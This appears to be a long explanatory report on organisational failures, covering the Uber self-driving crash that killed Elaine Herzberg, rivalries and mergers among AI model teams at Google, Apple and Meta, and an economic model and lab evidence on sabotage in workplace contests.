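At the permitted rate, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to its limit, so the software could not have reached that limit in time even without the delay. Police calculated that the car itself could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. By rough arithmetic, braking that hard from the moment the software registered the emergency would have slowed the car almost to a stop before it reached Herzberg.

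ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. This was a reasonable worry. In Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture*, former safety driver Ryan Kelley describes three hours in December 2017 in a car that kept braking hard for people on the pavement. He ended the shift with blurred vision. The manager responsible for safety then tried the car himself and took drivers off the route until engineers could fix it.

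A delay in braking makes sense only if someone else is ready to brake, but the operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed three contributing failures by ATG: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to ATG's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

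### Why Volvo's brakes were off

Volvo's system, marketed as City Safety, could warn the driver of a likely collision and then brake by itself. Volvo gave ATG the access it needed to switch the system off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, both companies considered the two systems incompatible, for two reasons:

- Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so either system might misread the other's signals.
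- The module that controls the brakes had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent it a command.

Each braking system could work in a car by itself, but there was no agreement about how the two would work together. ATG avoided the need for one by turning off Volvo's system during automated driving. American safety rules allowed this because they did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking.

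With Volvo's system switched off, the car relied on Uber's restricted braking and on the operator. The NTSB found that Uber's software was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's. It criticised ATG for switching off Volvo's system without replacing its "full capabilities". That is a narrower criticism than saying the two systems should always have run together.

Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle across the road, assuming each time that she walked in a straight line at a steady pace. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no help from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

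These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The results also appear to exceed City Safety's stated limits, which were a top speed of 43 mph for responding to pedestrians and a maximum speed reduction of 28 mph to avoid hitting one. The car was going almost 44 mph when the simulated braking began, so it had to slow by more than 30 mph to get below 10 mph. The NTSB's report does not explain the difference.

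Independent tests also suggest that Volvo's braking system could have helped, though less precisely. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, found that a Volvo saloon with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. These results seem to support the NTSB's cautious conclusion that Volvo's system "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

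ATG later solved both technical problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide when each system's braking command should take priority. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. The systems had really been incompatible, but engineers were able to fix that once the company thought the work was worth doing.

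Nothing in the NTSB's reports suggests that Volvo and Uber distrusted each other, or that rivalry inside ATG led to the decision to switch Volvo's system off. The two companies cooperated well enough to have it switch off automatically. Integration failed at an interface that both companies knew about.

### Smoother rides and fewer drivers

Business Insider's November 2018 investigation of ATG drew on accounts from seven current and former employees, and on internal emails and meeting notes. Its sources said ATG's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017, would shut it down. ATG was spending at least $600 million a year and trailing its competitors. Its head, Eric Meyhofer, planned to take Khosrowshahi on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

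Three changes in the autumn of 2017 bear on the crash:

- In September and October, ATG went from two people in each test car to one. Until then, one person had watched the road while a second recorded the car's mistakes on a laptop. ATG told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do, and that the change let it put more cars on the road.
- In November, a member of the product team circulated requirements for the year-end demonstration, which allowed one "bad experience" per ride. Engineers told Business Insider that with such immature software, a smoother ride meant ignoring some of the things the car detected.
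- Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve sharply on its own. They argued that such manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and that the safety driver would deal with any real threat. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

This email is probably the origin of the suppression that the NTSB later described, because it refers to suppressing "plans with emergency actions". According to the NTSB's more detailed account, the software waited one second and then braked up to a limit, but only if this would prevent the collision. Business Insider therefore overstates the restriction when it writes that the car could not brake hard at all.

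The engineers said they restricted the brakes for safety, and Kelley's experience shows that they had grounds for this. Business Insider claims only that a wish to impress the chief executive may have played a part. The timing is suggestive, and one employee pointed out that gentler reactions might also give a smoother ride.

The way the changes combined was a more serious problem. The engineers who restricted the brakes were relying on an alert human, but only weeks earlier the company had removed the second operator from the car and given the remaining one an extra task. The NTSB says removing the second operator mattered more because the car had already lost other protections.

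At the time, ATG had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Somebody may have considered all these decisions together, but nobody in the organisation had that as their main job.

ATG also measured progress partly by how many miles the cars drove without human help. Business Insider notes that focusing too much on this figure may pressure drivers not to take control when they should. Uber conceded in its safety report that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives".

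*Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, a commentary on the investigation, argues that the technical faults were secondary. All prototypes make dangerous mistakes, it says, so a developer's first duty is to have a good safety driver and good rules for supervising her. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, and it puts much of the blame on the managers who let one person do the job alone. ATG had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. They fired nine and retrained the other nine, so they had reason to know that drivers were getting distracted.

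### Pittsburgh and San Francisco

ATG had its headquarters in Pittsburgh, where Meyhofer and many colleagues had come from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and it also had teams in San Francisco. Everyone Business Insider interviewed said that the split between two sites with different engineering cultures was part of the problem. People in San Francisco complained that the Pittsburgh group were academics who had never built a real product and kept their well-paid jobs because they were friends of Meyhofer. The Pittsburgh group considered the San Francisco engineers whiny and ungrateful.

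One engineer who had worked closely with Meyhofer said that teams duplicated each other's work. A team might not know that another had disabled a feature, that a feature had failed its track test, or that drivers were complaining about how a car performed. "They only know their piece," the engineer said. Other employees said that each project team ran its own track tests and nobody oversaw testing as a whole. Conway's law holds that a system's design mirrors the communication structure of the organization that built it, so a car built this way would be expected to have gaps.

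However, the claim about disabled features comes from one person, who does not say which features or teams were involved. It could refer to the emergency braking, but nothing published shows that. The engineers who restricted the brakes sent an email about it, and the whole unit's training and procedures assumed that the operator would step in. So it would be a mistake to describe the crash as a case of San Francisco not knowing what Pittsburgh had switched off.

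Several sources also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly. One former engineer thought the bonus structure drove all the bad behaviour in the unit. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had recently abolished them. Even if more people received them, bonuses for speed mainly encourage people to skip tests. They give someone a reason to harm a colleague's work only if the colleague's failure improves that person's own chances, and Business Insider does not describe such a contest.

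A few days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed ATG's leaders to criticise how the unit ran its testing. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he complained of badly trained or vetted safety drivers and asked for a second person in every car. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) covers the same warning. Business Insider describes a similar email to Meyhofer from a lead safety driver, which may be the same message. This was open dissent, and the NTSB later agreed about the second person. The leaders had only days to act on the warning, though Business Insider's sources say Meyhofer had been getting frustrated with people he saw as naysayers.

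### Unhappy sources and a contented survey

Business Insider reports that in a leaked survey of ATG's staff from October 2018, 83% said the unit valued safety in developing its technology, and 82% felt able to report safety concerns without retaliation. Another 14% were neutral on each question. But in the same article, ten current and former employees describe a culture of fear, with a "hit list" of people who had asked awkward questions. Kelley believes that ATG fired him in January 2018 for raising safety concerns. Uber says that he let a car roll through a stop sign and did not report it, but eventually admitted it and apologised. Kelley denies the incident.

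The survey and the interviews can both be accurate. ATG had about 1,100 employees, so the 4% who did not feel safe reporting concerns would be about 44 people if everyone answered, several times the number Business Insider spoke to. Journalists also tend to hear from unhappy staff. But some employees believed the company was monitoring their messages and had bugged the conference rooms. Uber denied the monitoring and had the rooms checked to reassure people. Anyone with such fears might still have answered a company survey cautiously.

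The survey's main limitation is its timing. Uber ran it seven months after the crash, when the company had stopped testing on public roads and was rewriting its safety rules, so the results can't show whether people felt able to speak up in the months before Herzberg died. The reported questions also don't cover whether people in Pittsburgh trusted people in San Francisco.

At a company meeting after the first investigation came out, employees asked Khosrowshahi and Meyhofer about the alleged infighting between the two sites. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi repeatedly admitted that the company had screwed up. His admission was about the crash and does not confirm the infighting.

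The infighting is plausible, and several people described it independently, but there is little evidence linking it to the crash. The NTSB criticised ATG's safety culture at length without discussing relations between the two sites. Teams that get along can also have an inadequate safety culture, and most of the failures the NTSB listed, such as not reviewing the camera recordings, can be explained without infighting.

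Nobody found sabotage. The NTSB never raised the possibility, and Business Insider's sources complained of backstabbing teammates but did not accuse anyone of tampering with the car. Engineers did deliberately make the car less able to stop, but they openly told colleagues what they were doing and why, and there is no sign that they wanted anyone's work to fail.

### What Uber changed

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there, and in May ATG closed its Tempe operation. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

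Besides keeping Volvo's emergency braking on, ATG removed the one-second delay and allowed its own software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. ATG ran the crash data through the revised software and reported that it would have identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Like Volvo's simulation, this was a company's test of its own product, and ATG's engineers had already studied the crash.

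ATG put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It set up a separate safety department and made the operational safety and training teams independent of those developing and testing the software. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Business Insider reported that features that failed on the test track could no longer go into cars on public roads. It also reported that most of the senior leaders kept their jobs.

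The NTSB welcomed these changes but said they only began to address the problems. It asked ATG to finish its full safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more information about the safety of its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December, it agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a competing developer.

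## Rivalry and mergers between model teams in AI companies

Outsiders know more about the split between Google's two AI laboratories than about the rivalry inside Uber's self-driving unit, because Google announced the merger and one of the people who wanted it has since explained why. Apple and Meta also divided their AI work between groups that overlapped or distrusted each other. The cases at Google, Apple and Meta show duplicated work, delays and departures, but not sabotage or a safety accident.

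### Two laboratories training language models

The engineer Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. Researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google Research developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in products. Until 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its category for ventures with a less immediate impact.

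Despite these different reputations, both laboratories were training large language models by 2022. That spring, DeepMind and Google Research each published a paper on one of their models, about a week apart. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned), on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Google Research trained PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, on only 780 billion tokens. In the Chinchilla paper, DeepMind's researchers argued that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. For a fixed amount of computing power, they recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas PaLM had 1.4.

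The computing power needed for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, so PaLM's builders could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens with the same computing power, and it would have been much cheaper to run. It isn't publicly known whether they heard about DeepMind's result before they settled on a size. A single laboratory might also have committed to a size too early, but the company was paying two groups to work on the same expensive problem.

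Dean told the podcast Latent Space that he had written a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Two years earlier, he had said on stage that merging the laboratories let Google pool its computing power for one large effort (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). His criticism is more believable because he had led Google's AI research while its efforts were separate, so he was partly criticising his own arrangements.

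### What Google had to combine

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Brain and DeepMind into a unit called Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. In his own message, Hassabis asked for closer collaboration and simpler decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023).

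Hassabis ran the new unit, but he did not manage the person leading its main project. Dean became chief scientist, reported to Pichai, and headed the most important technical projects, beginning with the models that became Gemini. The announcement called this an "elevated role", while two unnamed people told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would not oversee large teams. Both descriptions could be accurate.

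The two groups also had different software. Victor's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* described hundreds of people rushing to finish Gemini in 2023 while they reconciled "everything from remote work to code". A large training run depends on programs that load the data, divide the calculations among thousands of chips and save progress in case something breaks. When two laboratories have written their own versions, staff have to give up familiar tools or spend time making the two sets work together. Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023.

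A year after the merger, some people in Google Research were still building models outside Google DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai announced that they would move into Google DeepMind so that the work needing the most computing power would happen in one place. He said Google had unified its machine-learning infrastructure teams, partly to allocate computing power better. He also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models.

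### A leading model, then a late one

Pichai credited the merger with speeding up Gemini. He was judging his own decision, so the reception of Gemini 3 in November 2025 is better evidence. Fortune (2025) reported immediate praise for its reasoning and coding. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every competing model and prompted OpenAI to declare an internal emergency.

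But Google had other advantages. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Dean says its chip designers talk a lot with the people building models. It was also spending heavily on data centres, and its co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to push the work along. Nobody knows how good Gemini 3 would have been if Google had given the same chips and money to two laboratories.

By the summer of 2026, Google was behind again. It had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model at the start of August. Reuters' *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* reported, from unnamed sources, that internal tests had shown the model lagging behind competitors in areas including coding. Two sources blamed limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, which had left coding and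 some other areas with fewer resources. Four blamed bureaucracy for slow releases.

If the sources are right about the project leaders, the competition continued after the merger, within a single model. Such competition is hard to avoid, as Dean explained to Latent Space. Google would love to train Gemini on data from 200 more languages, he said, but doing so would displace other abilities, such as programming in less common computer languages. Separate laboratories could each follow their own priorities, but when they share a model, some priorities have to give way to others.

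Three of the engineers who spoke to Nolan also blamed the delays on coding. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when, in the engineer's view, Google was too busy protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT. This explanation is partly hindsight, since reviewers praised Gemini 3's coding months after the supposed mistake. Google may have kept up with ordinary programming while neglecting *agentic* coding, where a model carries out a long series of programming steps by itself. A Google spokesperson acknowledged the company needed to improve in both.

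Within nine months, the merged laboratory produced Gemini 3, a leading model, and Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was late. It is hard to attribute either result to the merger without saying what else had changed.

### Half a dozen coding tools

Merging the laboratories did not unite the teams that turned their models into products. In April 2026, *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, reported that Google had about half a dozen coding products under different brands. One unnamed person said that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Google Labs, Android and the core engineering group were all pushing AI coding in different ways.

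Kathy Korevec, who had run one of the products before leaving for OpenAI, made the same complaint under her own name. She described smart teams "solving similar problems in slightly different ways" and blamed the system they worked in rather than their ability. The people Bloomberg interviewed thought the overlap had left Google without a clear product to offer businesses. Having several products isn't always wasteful, though, because a company can see which one customers prefer.

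Google's teams also had unequal access to competitors' tools. Most employees could not use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns, but they could request an exception for a business reason. Three former employees said that some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini itself. There were good reasons both to restrict these tools and to allow them, since a rival's coding tool might expose confidential code, but an engineer trying to catch up with that rival needs to know what its product can do.

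It may also have weakened feedback between teams, because Gemini developers who program with Claude Code would meet fewer of the faults that other Google engineers meet in Gemini every day. Bloomberg does not report that this happened. Engineers who tried the internal tools often ran out of capacity because teams were competing for computing power, according to Bloomberg, so some of their frustration had nothing to do with who could use Claude.

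A Google spokesperson said the company's internal tools had seen "tremendous adoption". Google planned to unite them under a platform called Antigravity, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, was working on this with the main engineering team. He had already become Google's first chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to a memo seen by Reuters and reported in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025).

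### Low morale and its several causes

In July 2026, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* cited half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees, mostly unnamed, who said that poor morale was contributing to late models. The delays could equally be causing the poor morale, since some of the employees said that being behind had worn people down.

Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in the same week. The merger is only one possible reason for such departures, and not the one staff mentioned most:

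- Competitors were offering more money, and some engineers wanted shares in a company about to go public.
- Staff were tired. Brin had told them in a memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, Fortune (2026) reports, and one engineer told Nolan about working such weeks for a long time.
- Google had agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned and said publicly that this was why.
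- London staff felt that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google denied it.

Google denied that low morale was delaying its models. It told Axios that it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that over 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted them. These are Google's own figures, but Axios's handful of sources can't refute them. Google and the sources could both be right, because an attrition rate gives losing Shazeer the same weight as losing a new graduate.

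There may also be fewer independent witnesses than news reports. An unnamed employee told Axios that Google had neglected agentic coding to defend its search business, and about two weeks later one of Nolan's engineers, who could be the same person, said almost the same thing.

### The August reorganisation

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and now reports to Pichai as a senior vice president. Dean left to start a company with another veteran engineer, Sanjay Ghemawat, and Google invested in it.

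Hassabis said he wanted time for science and the larger questions about advanced AI. Unnamed engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its separate identity. Google's spokesperson replied that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But Google also told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say over major decisions, which settles at least one question the 2023 arrangement had left open.

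Two sources told Reuters that at a staff meeting the next day, the leaders said several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) then reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move in early September to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Reuters' sources may have meant other teams, since "nontechnical" would be an odd description of a team that does this work.

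The published accounts do not show that this move led to the release of a dangerous model. It is also unclear from them whether the 90 people include the Responsible AI staff whom Pichai moved into DeepMind in 2024. If they do, Google has reversed its decision to put those staff next to the model builders.

### Apple's two groups and one Siri

Apple split the work on Siri, its voice assistant, between two executives. John Giannandrea ran the AI group, which included Siri, and Craig Federighi ran software engineering, including the iPhone operating system that Siri had to work with. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2025 that Federighi had also gathered hundreds of machine-learning engineers of his own. The report relied largely on unnamed former employees.

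They described open distrust. One of Giannandrea's deputies reportedly asked engineers to document a joint project in detail so that Federighi's group could not make them the scapegoat if it failed. This resembles the crowded Starliner meetings, but unlike those meetings, the documents might have helped someone find out what went wrong.

In June 2024 Apple had announced a Siri that could use information from a person's messages and take actions inside apps. In March 2025 it said the features would take longer than expected. Bloomberg reported, again citing unnamed sources, that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Cook put Siri under Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset and now reported to Federighi.

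Federighi gave a technical explanation, saying publicly that the first version of the new Siri's architecture could not reach the quality Apple wanted, so the company had moved to a second. According to Bloomberg's report of a staff meeting in August 2025, he told employees that Apple had tried to join one system for existing commands, such as setting timers, to another based on a large language model. The combination of two groups and two incompatible systems resembles Conway's law, though even a united team might have tried to keep the old system and add to it, because millions of customers used its commands.

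Apple announced in December 2025 that Giannandrea would retire. It hired Amar Subramanya to lead its work on models, machine-learning research and AI safety under Federighi. A month later Apple and Google said jointly that Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini, so part of Apple's remedy was to rely on another company's model team.

### Meta's research laboratory, product group and superintelligence unit

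The computer scientist Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013. FAIR's researchers built the first Llama language model, released in February 2023. That month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a separate product group for generative AI, which developed later versions of Llama. The Information reported in 2023 that researchers working on Llama and on another Meta language model had fought over computing power, and that many of the people who built the first Llama had left.

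The product group released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they were poorly received. Meta had entered an experimental version on a public ranking site, and it differed from the one people could download. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

LeCun later told the Financial Times that people had "fudged" the Llama 4 results a little, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had left Meta by then to start his own company, and he had not run the product group. Meta had earlier denied training the models on test questions. Even if LeCun is right, overstating a model's performance would be deception rather than sabotage.

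Zuckerberg responded by repeatedly reorganising Meta's AI teams. In May 2025 Meta split its product group into one team for AI products and another for the underlying models. In June it combined both teams with FAIR to form Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Wang's data-labelling company, Scale AI. In August Wang divided the unit into four groups, for frontier models, research, products and infrastructure. In October he cut about 600 jobs, none of them in the new frontier group.

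Wang told staff that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". Conway's arithmetic partly supports this, but a smaller team helps only if the lost conversations were unnecessary. The cuts fell on research, products and infrastructure, whose staff the frontier group might need.

New disputes soon followed. The New York Times reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that two senior executives wanted Wang's group to train models that would improve Meta's social feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Meta's models still improved. In August 2026, Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model ranked behind Meta's. Meta had also paid enormous sums to hire new researchers, so the reorganisation doesn't fully explain the improvement.

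### Comparing the remedies

All three companies replaced divided control with a more central leader, but they tried different combinations of the other remedies.

| | Google | Apple | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Hassabis in 2023, Kavukcuoglu in 2026 | Federighi over Siri and the models | Wang over research, models and AI products |
| One code base | Reconciled two laboratories' software; later planned to unite internal coding tools | Replaced the two joined Siri systems with a new architecture | Created one infrastructure group; its effect on code is unclear |
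| Shared computing budget | Pooled computing power for Gemini | None announced | None announced, though one group ran the infrastructure |
| Moved staff | Model builders and safety staff into DeepMind; some teams out again in 2026 | Siri from the AI group to software engineering | Repeated regrouping, expensive hiring and job cuts |

A single leader can settle disputes quickly, which would have helped the Starliner teams. But if that leader makes a bad decision, every team has to follow it. When Google had two laboratories, one might have invested in agentic coding while the other concentrated on chat. Google's experience after 2023 suggests that naming a head of the laboratory does little if the main project still has several leaders who disagree. A new reporting line also doesn't provide the go-betweens that Lawrence and Lorsch found in successful companies.

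Sharing code is a more promising remedy for failed integration, because engineers can test whether the combined system works. But it is slow and stops people from trying different approaches. Apple's problem was harder than agreeing on programming tools, because the two systems had to behave like one assistant.

Pooling computing power clearly prevents the waste of two teams separately paying for nearly the same training run, but it does not make chips less scarce. By 2026 DeepMind was competing for TPUs with Google Cloud, which needs them for paying customers, and Cloud executives hoped Kavukcuoglu would ease the tension, one source told Reuters. In its newsletter, SemiAnalysis blamed DeepMind's decline on poor allocation of computing power and departures from the reinforcement-learning teams. That is an outspoken industry analyst's opinion, but it agrees with what two of Reuters' sources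 said about coding.

Moving staff is the quickest of these remedies, but probably the hardest to judge when the staff being moved are responsible for finding problems in other teams' work. Inside DeepMind, Google's responsibility team was close to the models but answered to the people who wanted to release them. It will now answer to someone else in global affairs, which also has to defend Google's reputation.

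## When competition between teams rewards sabotage

Nobody has shown that the rivalries at Google, Apple and Meta led to sabotage, but economists have worked out when competitors would gain from it. The delivery van company plans to keep one detector and break up the losing team. If managers look only at which detector scores higher, Team A can win by improving its own or by making Team B's worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that a firm that pays people for outdoing their colleagues should therefore keep the pay gap between winners and losers fairly small.

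Edward Lazear, a labour economist, counted as sabotage any costly action that lowers a colleague's output. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, list refusing to cooperate and concealing information alongside destroying a colleague's tools. A finding about "sabotage" in this literature may therefore be about people who stopped helping rather than people who tampered with a colleague's work.

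### A contest between two equal teams

Suppose the two detector teams are equally good. Each chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into its own detector and how much sabotage, *s*, to direct at the other one. Team A's output is

output(A) = e(A) − s(B) + luck(A)

and Team B's is the same with the letters swapped. The team with the higher output wins. The prize gap, *W*, is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive.

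Team A's lead over Team B is e(A) + s(A) − e(B) − s(B), plus the difference in their luck, so one more unit of sabotage adds as much to the lead as one more unit of effort. When the teams are level, an extra unit of lead raises Team A's chance of winning by *g*, the probability density of the luck difference at zero. If luck varies a lot, *g* is small, because a small lead rarely decides the contest. An extra unit of either effort or sabotage is worth W × *g* to the team.

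Effort costs a·e²/2 and sabotage costs c·s²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The next unit of effort costs about a·e, and the next unit of sabotage about c·s. A team keeps going until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

a·e = W·g, so e = W·g/a

c·s = W·g, so s = W·g/c

Team B faces the same choice and makes the same decision, so the teams do end up level, as the calculation assumed.

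Let W = 100, g = 0.02, a = 0.1 and c = 0.4. An extra unit of lead is then worth 100 × 0.02 = 2. Each team chooses 2/0.1 = 20 units of effort and 2/0.4 = 5 units of sabotage, and its average output is 20 − 5 = 15.

Both teams still have an even chance of winning, just as they would if neither had sabotaged the other. But neither wants to stop alone. If Team A gave up its 5 units of sabotage, it would save 5, but its chance of winning the prize of 100 would fall by almost ten percentage points.

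The result depends heavily on whether sabotage is harder than productive work. Harbring and Irlenbusch assume that it is, because saboteurs also have to hide what they do. In *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004) assume that sabotage is easier than work for aggressive workers, whom they call hawks, and find that a contest between two hawks produces negative output. In the van example, lowering *c* to 0.05 would raise sabotage to 40 and leave each team with an output of −20. Deleting images of cyclists takes minutes, while building a better detector takes months, so conscience and the risk of getting caught are the main deterrents to sabotage in an AI company.

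### Three ways to reduce the sabotage

Lazear's remedy is to narrow the prize gap. If the company halves *W* to 50, sabotage falls from 5 to 2.5. But effort also falls, from 20 to 10, because the same prize motivates both.

The company could instead keep the contest and pay each team a bonus, *b*, for every unit that the two teams produce together. An extra unit of effort now brings in W·g + b. An extra unit of sabotage still brings in W·g through the contest, but it also destroys a unit of joint output, which costs the saboteur *b*:

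e = (W·g + b)/a

s = (W·g − b)/c, but never below zero

With b = 1, effort rises to 30 and sabotage falls to 2.5. With b = 2, sabotage stops because a team that hurts its rival loses as much in bonus as it gains.

A penalty for sabotage reduces sabotage without changing effort. Suppose the company detects a tenth of all sabotage and fines the team 10 for each unit it detects. The expected penalty is 1 per unit, so sabotage falls to (2 − 1)/0.4 = 2.5, while effort stays at 20.

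| | Effort | Sabotage | Output per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize gap of 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Prize gap of 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Gap of 100, joint bonus of 1 | 30 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Gap of 100, joint bonus of 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Gap of 100, expected penalty of 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

The joint bonus looks best in the table, but it is expensive. With b = 1, the teams produce 55 units between them, and the company pays each team 55 on top of the prize, although it may recover some of this by offering lower basic pay. Penalties are cheaper, but they depend on catching people, and the company can seldom tell from a damaged model who damaged it. If it detected one unit of sabotage in a hundred, it would need a fine of 100 to have the same effect, and there is a limit to how severely an employer can punish an engineer.

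### Students, prizes and sabotage

Because people hide sabotage at work, most of the evidence comes from laboratories. Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four, each with one employer and three workers, that stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round the employer chose the total pay and a prize gap of 0 to 192 points. Each worker then chose how much effort to put into raising their own output and how much sabotage to use to lower the output of both other workers. The worker whose output was highest after a random adjustment won the prize. Sabotage cost more than the same amount of effort, as in the van example.

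Sabotage and effort both rose with the prize gap, but less than the model predicts:

| Increase for each extra point of prize gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.292 | 0.110 |
| Sabotage | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| Output | 0.125 | 0.030 |

Sabotage was closer to its prediction than effort was, so a bigger prize bought the employer very little extra output.

The model also fails in what should be the easiest case to predict, when everyone is paid equally. Nobody then gains by hurting a colleague, so sabotage should be zero, but in the basic version it averaged 5.7 units, compared with 11.0 when there was a prize. About half of the sabotage in the prize contests may have had nothing to do with the prize. That version used neutral language, asking workers to choose "number A" and "number B", so some may not have seen the second number as harmful.

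In another version, the researchers called the activity "sabotage" and described the players as an employer and employees. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1, mostly because it fell from 5.7 to 2.3 under equal pay. With a prize to win, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Calling harmful behaviour by its name takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it seems to help least when people have something to gain.

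Letting the whole group exchange messages worked better. Average sabotage fell to 4.4, partly because employers and workers agreed on high, equal pay in return for hard work. Average sabotage fell even in contests, to 8.2. But the benefit disappeared in the last round, when the players had no more rounds to play together.

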